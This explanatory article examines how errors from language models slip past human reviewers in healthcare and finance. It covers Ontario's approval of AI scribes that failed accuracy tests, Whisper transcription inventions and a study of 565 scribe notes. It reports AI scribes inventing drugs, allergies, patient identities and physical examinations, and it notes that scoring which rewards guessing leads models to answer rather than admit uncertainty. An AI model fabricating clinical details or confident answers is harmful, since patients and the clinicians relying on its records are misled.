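# Language models in hospitals, banks and cars: how errors get past the people responsible

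## How small error rates turn into harm

Hospitals, banks and carmakers now use language models for work in which a mistake can injure or ruin someone. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it until its predictions are good. A hospital may use one in an AI scribe, software that drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A bank may use one to answer customers, and a carmaker may use one to talk to drivers. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the output before it takes effect and can reject it.

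The strongest form of the concern about this arrangement is that good performance weakens the safeguard. A manager reads that the system is 99% accurate and, since many employees do no better, treats the remaining 1% as normal for any process. Reviewers who find nothing wrong all day begin to skim. Their hours cost money and produce no visible result, so managers cut those hours in the next budget. Nobody has behaved badly by ordinary office standards, but the errors still enter medical records and bank accounts, where they affect people who had no part in these decisions.

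Much AI output seems to be used without review. Accounting Today's *Humans* reports a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review all of its content before use. About as many said people check a fifth of it or less. But the question covered everything an organisation generates, and a hospital that doesn't check its slogans may well check every discharge letter.

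### Why the errors are hard to see

Language models make things up in fluent sentences because their first round of training teaches them whatever recurs in the text, such as spelling and grammar, but cannot teach them facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically. In the simplified setting it analyses, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. When researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*.

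An invented statement, which the field calls a hallucination, is something a model writes that has no basis in the material it had to work from. An omission is something important that the output leaves out, and it is harder for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page shows it. A doctor reading a draft note can notice a drug that nobody mentioned, but has to remember the patient's allergy to notice that it is missing.

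Later rounds of training reduce invented statements, but the way developers score models works against this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that holds back. Kalai and colleagues compare two older OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it answered nearly everything and over three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have picked the more dangerous model.

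People tend to give some warning that they may be wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, note that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have built their checks around these patterns, which is why casinos rotate their dealers and surgical teams count their instruments. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points, and as confidently as when they are right. Current models make fewer of the absurd mistakes they had in mind, but the errors still come without warning. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six document tasks from financial services and had them state their confidence in each answer. On summaries of real public filings, a measure of how well that confidence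 separated right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

### What gets past the reviewer

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error, under a stated definition of error. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. What gets through is then a multiplication:

*errors remaining = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital group's AI scribes draft 1,000,000 notes a year, that 1% of the drafts contain a serious error, and that doctors catch 60% of those errors. The doctors would correct 6,000 of the 10,000 serious errors, and the other 4,000 would go into patients' records, about eleven a day. After review, 99.6% of the notes would be free of serious error, and managers tend to be shown figures like this percentage.

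*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) both start from this multiplication. But the numbers being multiplied can change, and the catch rate in particular tends to fall as the error rate falls. One cause is perceptual. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where losses are high, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

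Another cause is how reviewers are paid. Yin and colleagues consider a reviewer whose effort nobody can observe and whose pay depends on whether the final output is correct. If the AI errs once in a hundred tasks, effort changes the result in at most one task in a hundred, so the reviewer has little reason to try. If the AI errs once in a thousand, the gain from effort is ten times smaller, and under simple pay schemes the employer must offer at least ten times as much to keep the reviewer trying. More sophisticated schemes based on accuracy slow this growth in pay, but Yin and colleagues prove that none stops it. They propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying a bonus for finding them. The proof assumes a reviewer who cares only about pay and effort, which describes some outsourced checkers fairly well but most doctors poorly. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight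 Harder*, which summarises related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, a rational leader may choose to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, which pay doesn't explain. It is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it, and experiments have found it in trained professionals. Organisations have a similar weakness called the normalisation of deviance, in which a known fault comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers had grown used to damaged seals on flights that returned safely. A hospital whose model has a 1% error rate can grow used to errors in the same way, because most of them turn out to be harmless.

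Mistaken trust can lead a checker to check less and miss errors, even without human psychology. Lijo had a language model check AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When its instructions gave a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show how strongly human reviewers would react.

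When a tool becomes much more accurate, the people checking it may become less alert, but that alone will usually cancel only part of the gain. In the scribe example, suppose the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% and the less alert doctors catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. Then 800 errors remain, twice as many as if the doctors had stayed alert, but a fifth of the original 4,000. The total can rise if volume also grows. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals go up by half.

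Some systems, such as fraud detectors and drug-interaction warnings, limit the demands on people's attention by raising an alert only when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer harmful cases but flags more harmless ones. Beyond some point, lowering it further stops helping because people stop responding to the alerts. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) quotes medical researchers on "alert fatigue", in which doctors get so many drug warnings that they ignore them or switch them off.

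A threshold also needs a useful confidence score. Ahuja found that when a tool gives no confidence level, reviewers must check all its output because they have no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring sources and a stated confidence cut the share needing review to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups.

### The manager's rule

A manager deciding whether to pay for review can use a second formula. Checking pays when

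*error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a check*

Suppose the error rate is still 1%, checks still catch 60% of errors, and each check costs $10. If a serious error costs $5,000, each check prevents $30 of loss on average and is well worth making. If an error costs $500, each check prevents only $3 on average, so the manager should stop checking. Checks break even when an error costs about $1,667.

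This rule is sensible, as it would be for any inspection, but it can cancel much of the benefit of a more accurate tool. If the error rate falls to 0.3% while a serious error still costs $5,000, a $10 check prevents only $9 of loss. The manager therefore drops the checks, and 3,000 errors reach patients each year, compared with 1,200 if the checks had been kept. The tool makes less than a third as many errors as before, but patients see only a quarter fewer. Lijo proves a more general version: until the model is good enough not to check at all, a worker who checks optimally lets errors through at the same rate however good the model is, and improvements only make the work faster.

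In one of Lijo's examples, a missed error takes ten hours to fix, and checking is no longer worthwhile once the model errs less than about 0.85% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the organisation must audit 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no errors.

The rule misleads mainly because the loss per error is an average over very unequal cases. Suppose 99 of every 100 serious errors cost $1,000 each and the other, a fatal dose or a missed cancer, costs $400,000. The average is just under $5,000, which makes checking clearly worthwhile. But a manager who uses the typical loss of $1,000 will calculate a benefit of $6 and stop checking. A pilot will probably seem to confirm that decision, because the chance of meeting even one of the expensive errors in 1,000 notes is about one in ten.

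If a mistake costs a patient $4,500 in lost wages and further treatment and costs the hospital $500 in staff time, checking for such mistakes can save money overall but lose money for the hospital, which bears only $500 of the $5,000 loss. Lawsuits and regulators push some of the loss back onto the hospital, but only for errors that someone discovers and traces.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether the same error keeps recurring. Software that misreads a code does so on every file where the code appears, while a person might do so on only a few. An accounting-firm executive told Accounting Today that a misclassification a human might make in one month "could be repeated thousands of times automatically". So a 1% error rate may mean that every patient runs a 1% risk, or that the scribe fails 20% of the time for the 5% of patients whose accent it handles badly. One repair can fix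 every case, but somebody has to spot the pattern first, and a second AI may miss it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when the checker shares the failure modes of the system it checks, their errors coincide, and the work looks verified while its quality falls.

Finally, an error rate depends on who counts the errors, which ones they call severe, and whether they count by sentence or by note. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment plans. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of under 1 per 100,000, which would mean fewer than ten severe errors in a million notes. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), its accuracy claims led four major Texas hospitals to hand over patient data. The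 attorney general's investigation found the figures "likely inaccurate", Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports, but the company denied wrongdoing and denied misstating its rate. The unit matters because if 1% of sentences are wrong and a note has fifty sentences, about 40% of notes contain an error.

Independent counts can also be wrong. Ahuja found that one answer in the key used to score the models was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja's results also show how much depends on the length of testing. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 produced a fully correct run on a single case, which is about what a sales demonstration requires. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across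 repeated runs. Ahuja set that standard, but a regulated firm could hardly ask for much less.

Users are also unreliable at counting errors. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) classes 85.6% of failures among the least practised users as invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most practised. The practised users had more failures in total, 64% against 24%, which the paper attributes partly to their pushing back and so exposing failures. An organisation that measured errors by complaints would therefore conclude that the tool worked better for its novices.

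### Compared with the people it replaces

The manager can fairly reply to much of this that people make mistakes too. Tired doctors mishear, misfile and forget. If 2% of the notes doctors wrote unaided had a serious error (again an invented figure), a million notes would include 20,000 with serious errors, and a system that let through 4,000 would prevent 16,000. A hospital that rejected the tool because of the 4,000 would do harm that no newspaper would report. The fair comparison is with the process the tool replaces, so it isn't enough to point out that the AI made an error. Lijo's accounting includes this comparison by auditing finished work blind, with and without the tool, and taking the difference in errors, which can favour the tool.

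The comparison can also go against the model. Lijo cites a trial in which consultants with a language model were 25% faster on tasks the model handled well. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. That model is long out of date, but performance still varies by task. In Ahuja's tests, every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents perfectly. When checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions, the models succeeded about 80% of the time overall, and one of the four succeeded only 32% of the time. So a claim that a model is "better than a person" applies only to a particular task, and it needs an error rate for the old process, which the organisation may never have measured.

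A lower error rate can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Selbst, a law professor, imagines a hospital where AI cuts the share of misdiagnosed cancer screenings from 10% to 5%. Because machines err differently from people, the old process would probably have diagnosed most of the patients in that 5% correctly.

Selbst examines whether negligence law can help people harmed by such errors. A negligence claim has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Selbst was writing about decision-support tools, before language models were in wide use. These tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot, so a doctor faced with a surprising recommendation often has no principled way to tell an insight from an error, and the truth may emerge only when a patient is injured. A court can then judge only the decision to adopt the tool, which was reasonable if the tool reduces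 errors overall. Blaming the doctor for missing an error that no human could detect would be strict liability, which means liability without fault. Errors thus become, in Selbst's phrase, "statistical certainties embedded within the technology", and the injured person has nobody to sue. A claim against the manufacturer is also hard to win, since no tool is perfect and one error does not prove a defect. Selbst suggests looking outside fault, to strict liability, broad insurance or regulation in advance.

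The argument has limits, some of which Selbst concedes. Staff at Duke's hospitals got a sense of a sepsis-detection system's failings as they used it, and courts can come to expect users to spot errors they can learn to recognize. The premise is also weaker for language models. A doctor may be unable to judge from a risk score whether a patient has diabetes, but a doctor who was in the room knows whether anyone mentioned diabetes. A careful reader can catch an invented line in a clinical note, so signing the note may well be negligent.

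Selbst sees two ways for courts to treat a lapse of attention that most people in the same position would have. They can demand extraordinary vigilance, in which case fewer doctors and drivers will use the tools, or they can require only average vigilance, which will leave more injured people without compensation.

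## Ontario's approval of AI note-takers for doctors

In April 2025 the government of Ontario, Canada, gave the province's doctors a list of 20 AI scribes it had approved, although evaluators had found mistakes in the notes produced by every one. Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, made this public on 12 May 2026 in a special report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. Her staff worked from the bids, the scores and the comments evaluators had written at the time, and did not run the products themselves. Readers can therefore follow how products with known faults won approval.

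The government had good reason to want scribes, because doctors had long complained about paperwork. The Ontario Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, reports in *5 things physicians should know about AI scribe technology* that six scribes cut documentation time by 70% to 90% on average in a trial the province funded. The Ministry of Health started a scribe programme and paid part of its cost. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed the selection process in consultation with the ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Doctors can buy a scribe that isn't on the list, or none at all, but Supply Ontario advertises the listed products to them as "safe, secure, and vetted".

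### The scoring

Supply Ontario chose vendors in two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their own products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored the vendors that had made the declaration out of 530. A vendor needed a total of 371 points (70%), and no criterion had its own minimum.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
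|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30.0% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 22.6% | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 1.9% | 6 |
| System security, apart from the next two rows | 63 | 11.9% | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 1.9% | 3 |
| Independent security report | 20 | 3.8% | 7 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10.0% | 47 |
| Clinical format (templates, several speakers, languages) | 47 | 8.9% | 43 |
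| Business (interface, training, pricing) | 28 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 3.8% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still collect 510 points, far more than the 371 it needed to pass. If it also scored zero for security and bias, which were worth 103 points together, it could still pass with 407. The accuracy score mattered little for typical vendors too. The average approved vendor had 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would still have passed with 393 without those 12.

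Presence in Ontario, which covered things like ownership, local partnerships and the location of the headquarters, counted for almost eight times as much as accuracy. It was worth 159 of the 530 points, and passing took 371, so a firm with no presence in the province needed full marks on everything else. A firm that scored zero for accuracy could lose another 139 points and still pass. A government may have decent reasons to prefer local suppliers, but they have nothing to do with whether a note names the right drug.

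Supply Ontario also considered accuracy elsewhere. The first-stage declaration covered the quality of notes, and the points for clinical format depended partly on whether the vendor kept monitoring and improving its accuracy. But only the 20 points were based on notes that the products had written.

Supply Ontario also accepted other vendor claims without verifying them. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no independent security report or certification, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessments. The rules let vendors give a date for producing these documents instead, and all the vendors declared that they had them. Evaluators also accepted the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Yet in July 2026 Supply Ontario was still telling clinicians, in its public description of the scheme, *Tender-20123*, that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized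 certification".

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, consider this reliance on vendors' claims the most important finding, ahead of the errors that made headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the reliance matters even though the list is optional, because officials had assured doctors that the products met provincial requirements. A doctor who believes somebody has already checked the scribe has less reason to check it.

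### Two recordings, forty notes

For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of a consultation. The vendors ran the recordings through their products offline and submitted the resulting notes with a signed statement that they had not edited the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

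Nine of the 20 products invented information. Some notes included referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others stated "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, though neither subject had come up. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

Omission was the most common error in the test, and it is also the kind a doctor is least likely to spot afterwards. The auditors write that 17 of the 20 products missed key details about the patient's mental health. Six products did so in both tests and eleven in one, so 23 of the 40 notes had gaps. The auditors' chart counts only the six under "incomplete information", which makes omission look like the rarest kind of error.

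Two recordings are far too few to measure an error rate. A product that makes a serious mistake in one note out of ten would still have an 81% chance of making none in two recordings. A product ten times as reliable would have a 98% chance, so two notes without a serious mistake would be only weak evidence of which kind of product was being tested.

Failures in such a short test are more informative. If each product had recorded the wrong drug in 1% of notes, each would have had about a 2% chance of doing so in two recordings, and most likely none of the 20 would have failed, but 12 did. However, all 20 worked from the same two conversations, so one unclear drug name could explain most of the failures. Some of the products may also have made the same mistake because they used the same underlying speech or language model. The test is good evidence that many of them could get a drug wrong in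 an ordinary consultation, but poor evidence of how often they did.

The conditions probably also favoured the vendors. Nobody watched them produce the notes, so they could have run a recording several times or altered the result, as the Auditor General of Ontario points out. If any of them picked their best attempt, the results understate the problem. However, Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, says in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) that the tests date from 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. He is surely right about models in general, so the 12 in 20 figure is not a reliable description of the same products today. A new test could show how much each of them has improved.

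### The doctor's review

Approving imperfect scribes makes sense if doctors correct the notes, and the authorities had asked them to. OntarioMD issued guidelines on reviewing the notes by hand. The CPSO, the province's medical regulator, told doctors in *Using AI scribes in your practice* (2024) that they were responsible for the accuracy of the note and should review it before accepting it. The OMA's *AI scribe guidance tips* advised reviewing and editing the output every time. Newer guidelines are slightly looser. Those in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta call for human review "before or soon after" the text enters the record, according to Mondaq's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines*.

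Supply Ontario did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had read each note. The safeguard was therefore only an instruction, and nobody could tell from the system which notes a doctor had read. Spence recommended that vendors add a confirmation step. A tired doctor could still click a box without reading the note, but the step would at least stop unread notes from entering the record without anyone vouching for them.

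Spence pointed to England as a comparison. On 27 April 2025, the day Ontario's list took effect, NHS England published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* explains that the guidance treats software that writes summaries for a medical purpose as a medical device. According to Spence, hospitals and clinicians were to use only scribes registered as Class I devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). PharmiWeb reported that vendors also had to keep a technical file and evidence of clinical safety assessments.

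That was more than Ontario asked for, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and the manufacturers of most Class I devices declare that their own products comply, with no outside assessor. The national list of 19 suppliers that the health service launched in January 2026, described in NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), is also self-certified, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves all assurance to local organisations. In July 2026 the MHRA explained in *Ambient voice technology enabled products* that some scribes are not medical devices. English hospitals, much like doctors in Ontario, may have to find out for themselves how often a scribe gets a drug wrong.

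### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded that the errors occurred only in testing and that medical practitioners would always review the notes. He also said doctors using AI scribes were saving five to seven hours a week, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*.

The errors occurred in testing, but Supply Ontario approved the products that made them. Doctors were already using AI scribes, and Spence had recently asked her own doctor to look over the transcript of her visit. Crawford also said, in CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing. That protects the patient on the day of the visit, but does less if another doctor opens the record a year later and finds the wrong drug in it.

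The health ministry added that about 5,000 physicians were using scribes and that it knew of no reports of patient harm, according to *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* (Giancola and Vescera, June 2026). This is some evidence that scribes are not often causing grave injuries, since some cases would probably have come to light. But harm gets reported as a scribe error only if someone notices it, traces it to a line in a note, and traces that line to the software. If each of those doctors writes 20 notes a day, together they produce 100,000 a day, which could contain many small errors without anyone making that connection.

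Doctors who use scribes mostly sided with the minister. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared the scribe to a medical student whose notes the doctor corrects, Glauser reports. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, described catching two errors. His scribe had written Iraq instead of Iran in one patient's note, and had recorded that someone who had two drinks a week didn't drink. These examples show that attentive doctors find errors, but not how many they miss, since a doctor can only describe the errors he noticed. Studies that compare notes with recordings are a better guide to that.

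Scribes save doctors time, but the savings may be smaller than the minister's figure. Glauser cites a study of five American academic medical centres in which scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, or 80 minutes over a 40-hour week. The article also cites an American study in which burnout among 263 physicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Doctors with less burnout presumably make fewer mistakes of other kinds. If Ontario had refused to approve any scribe, doctors could still have found their own. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and sent it to current and former staff.

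### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

Spence made five recommendations to Supply Ontario, which accepted four and part of the fifth. It refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future purchases because it considered the combined weight of the mandatory and scored criteria appropriate. Vendors had vouched for their own compliance with the mandatory criteria. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases. That could matter more than the weights, since a product that falls below a minimum is rejected however well it scores on other criteria. But the agency said the minimums were meant to emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy.

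The agency's other answers were agreements, some of them hedged:

- On the doctor's confirmation, it would work with vendors on whether a mandatory step was feasible in future purchases, and would draw on guidelines from Ontario's privacy commissioner.
- It had written a yearly independent security report into all current scribe contracts, and would consider requiring such reports from bidders "where feasible".
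- Vendors in future AI purchases would have to hand over the results of bias tests. In the scribe purchase they had only to describe their controls against faults such as mishearing some accents.
- It would "consider" live demonstrations. Spence had recommended making them mandatory.

Of these, only the yearly security report clearly applies to the scribes already on the list. Supply Ontario reopened the list in January 2026, before the audit came out, but barred existing vendors from applying (Supply Ontario, 2026), so the new round gave it no occasion to retest their products. By July the list had grown to 29. The arrangement runs until April 2028, with an option for another year.

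Giancola and Vescera found that the website of ADGScribe, one of the original 20, carried praise from two doctors whom they could not find on any Canadian medical register, and that the doctors' portraits appeared elsewhere online under other names. The company did not answer their questions, and the product was still on the list in July. France Gélinas, the health critic of the opposition New Democrats, wants the province to restart the process and make every vendor reapply. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care*, urge patients to refuse scribes, arguing in part that a clinician's review does not guarantee accuracy.

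Supply Ontario's next big health purchase is a single province-wide electronic medical record system for primary care. Before bidding starts, Raza and Spithoff want the agency to apply what it has learned, and above all to have someone other than the vendors verify their claims.

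## How often three AI note-takers were wrong

Ontario's evaluators judged two notes from each product, which is too few to give an error rate. Researchers have studied larger samples, and one early figure is for speech recognition. An AI scribe typically transcribes the consultation, then has a language model write the note from the transcript, so anything the transcription software makes up can end up in a patient's record.

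*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In spring 2023 the researchers ran 13,140 recordings through it, each about a sentence long. The recordings came from research interviews in which people talked about their lives or retold fairy tales, and some of the speakers had aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Whisper sometimes added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke. These inventions usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers ran each recording twice, compared the transcripts and checked the differences by hand. They found inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4% (the paper rounds this to about 1%). When one speaker trailed off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The researchers classed 38% of the inventions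 as harmful, for example because they described violence or gave someone an illness. Inventions were more common where speakers left long pauses, as people with aphasia tend to. The method would have missed any invention that came out the same way twice, and none of the recordings was a medical consultation.

OpenAI now offers developers two successors to Whisper, according to *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* says the company had already reported that a model from December 2025 produced 89% fewer inventions than Whisper. But many people still use Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as the default for open speech recognition, partly because it covers 99 languages, and reports that it still writes sentences for audio with no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts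 in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recognisers from other developers did so for 25% to 29% of recordings of noise. These tests used only audio without speech, which is the hardest case, so they don't predict how a scribe will handle ordinary talk. Consultations do contain silences, though, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

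### Counting errors in 565 notes

An invented sentence in a transcript may not reach the finished note, so somebody has to check the notes themselves. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes from three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C without naming the products. They put the same 142 consultations through all three, mostly in August 2026. In 57 of these, British clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40 and planted details in 30 of them that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C worked from recordings, while Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

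Language models then searched the notes for errors:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, compared each note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the other it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each proposed error and dropped the ones it rated low, which left 5,898.
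3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed all 5,898, under instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject. Where they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

The reviewers upheld 618 of the 5,898 findings, or about one in ten. Several passes often found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings amount to about 265 separate errors. These errors were in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total.

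The count leaves out any real error that no pass proposed, that the filter dropped or that the reviewers rejected. It could also include false errors, so two clinicians checked samples. The lead author, a physician, judged 30 items without knowing which of them the models had upheld, and accepted 20 of the 21 upheld findings. An outside clinician accepted all 12 upheld findings in a separate sample. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those too. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have been inclined to accept any error they were shown, which would be automation bias. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their design.

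The 31.3% error rate also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British consultations, 28.3% from the American visits and 18.3% from the scripts with planted details. The planted details therefore did not inflate the result, and without the team's own scripts the rate would have been about 37%. Real consultations are longer and messier than acted ones, and nobody knows how much that would change the rate.

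The research took place at Composo, the lead author's employer, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to gain if buyers worry about error rates. But the team published its instructions, its code and all 618 findings with the evidence from the transcripts, so others can use the same method to test other products. The team withheld the scribes' notes because the products' terms restrict republication, so outsiders can't fully recheck these results.

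### What the scribes got wrong

The table lists the five largest groups of errors, along with a small one that fits no category in earlier studies of scribes.

| Kind of error | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
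| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 |

The medication errors could harm patients. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and Scribe B recorded half that dose. Scribe C recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps as a blood-pressure drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so the error could lead one to withhold it.

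In many of the findings, as with the aspirin allergy, the scribe filled a gap in the recording with something specific. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. It also described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked such gaps as unknown, so how often they filled them in is unclear.

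Scribes B and C recorded physical examination findings for remote consultations, although a clinician can't physically examine a patient over the phone. In one consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had an examination section describing the rash. It presented what the patient had reported as the clinician's own observation, which the next doctor to read the note would probably give more weight. The study found this error in ten consultations but had no reliable count of how many were remote, so again there is no rate.

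The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. The clinician proposed it and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but Scribe A recorded "Thumb spica applied". All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show only that the error can happen. In a related and more common error, with 46 findings, the scribes recorded a plan or an option as something already done, such as an ECG (a heart tracing) that the patient still had to book, or two antibiotics prescribed when the clinician had only offered a choice between them. A doctor who believes the ECG was done may not request it again.

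All 53 missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, in both of its formats. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the advice and no diagnosis. The product's template probably causes this kind of error.

None of the scribes had access to a patient's record. In a clinic that connects its scribe to the record system, the name, sex and date would come from there, and the scribe would not turn "yesterday" into 9 August 2026, the day before the researchers ran the test. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the invented identities and dates. It fell to 24.8%, because 37 of the 177 faulty notes had no other errors. The researchers warn against treating 24.8% as the rate for a connected scribe, since a record might prevent other errors too. A record might also contradict the recording, and the study did not test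 what a scribe does in that case.

### The same notes under different rules

Fox and colleagues then tested their own method by having Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate if it could pass as a paraphrase, a standard abbreviation, a justified inference or something clinically immaterial, and to reject it when in doubt. The lenient instruction was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor or arguable.

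| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus GPT-5.4 for disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28% and 97% of the notes were faulty, depending on the rule. Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 when each was the reviewer.

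Much of the difference comes from what each review counted as an error. Of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, 4.3% were upheld under the strict rule and 88.5% under the lenient one. Whether an allergy that appears only in the paragraph on family history counts as recorded depends on whether the next doctor will read that paragraph. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had upheld. Both standards therefore accept those errors, and the models that graded all 618 findings for severity rated about three-quarters of them as likely to change a patient's care or safety. But the strict rule also excluded serious errors. The clinicians saw 13 of the rejected candidates and graded 11 as critical, though all 13 came from a group that the models had rated important.

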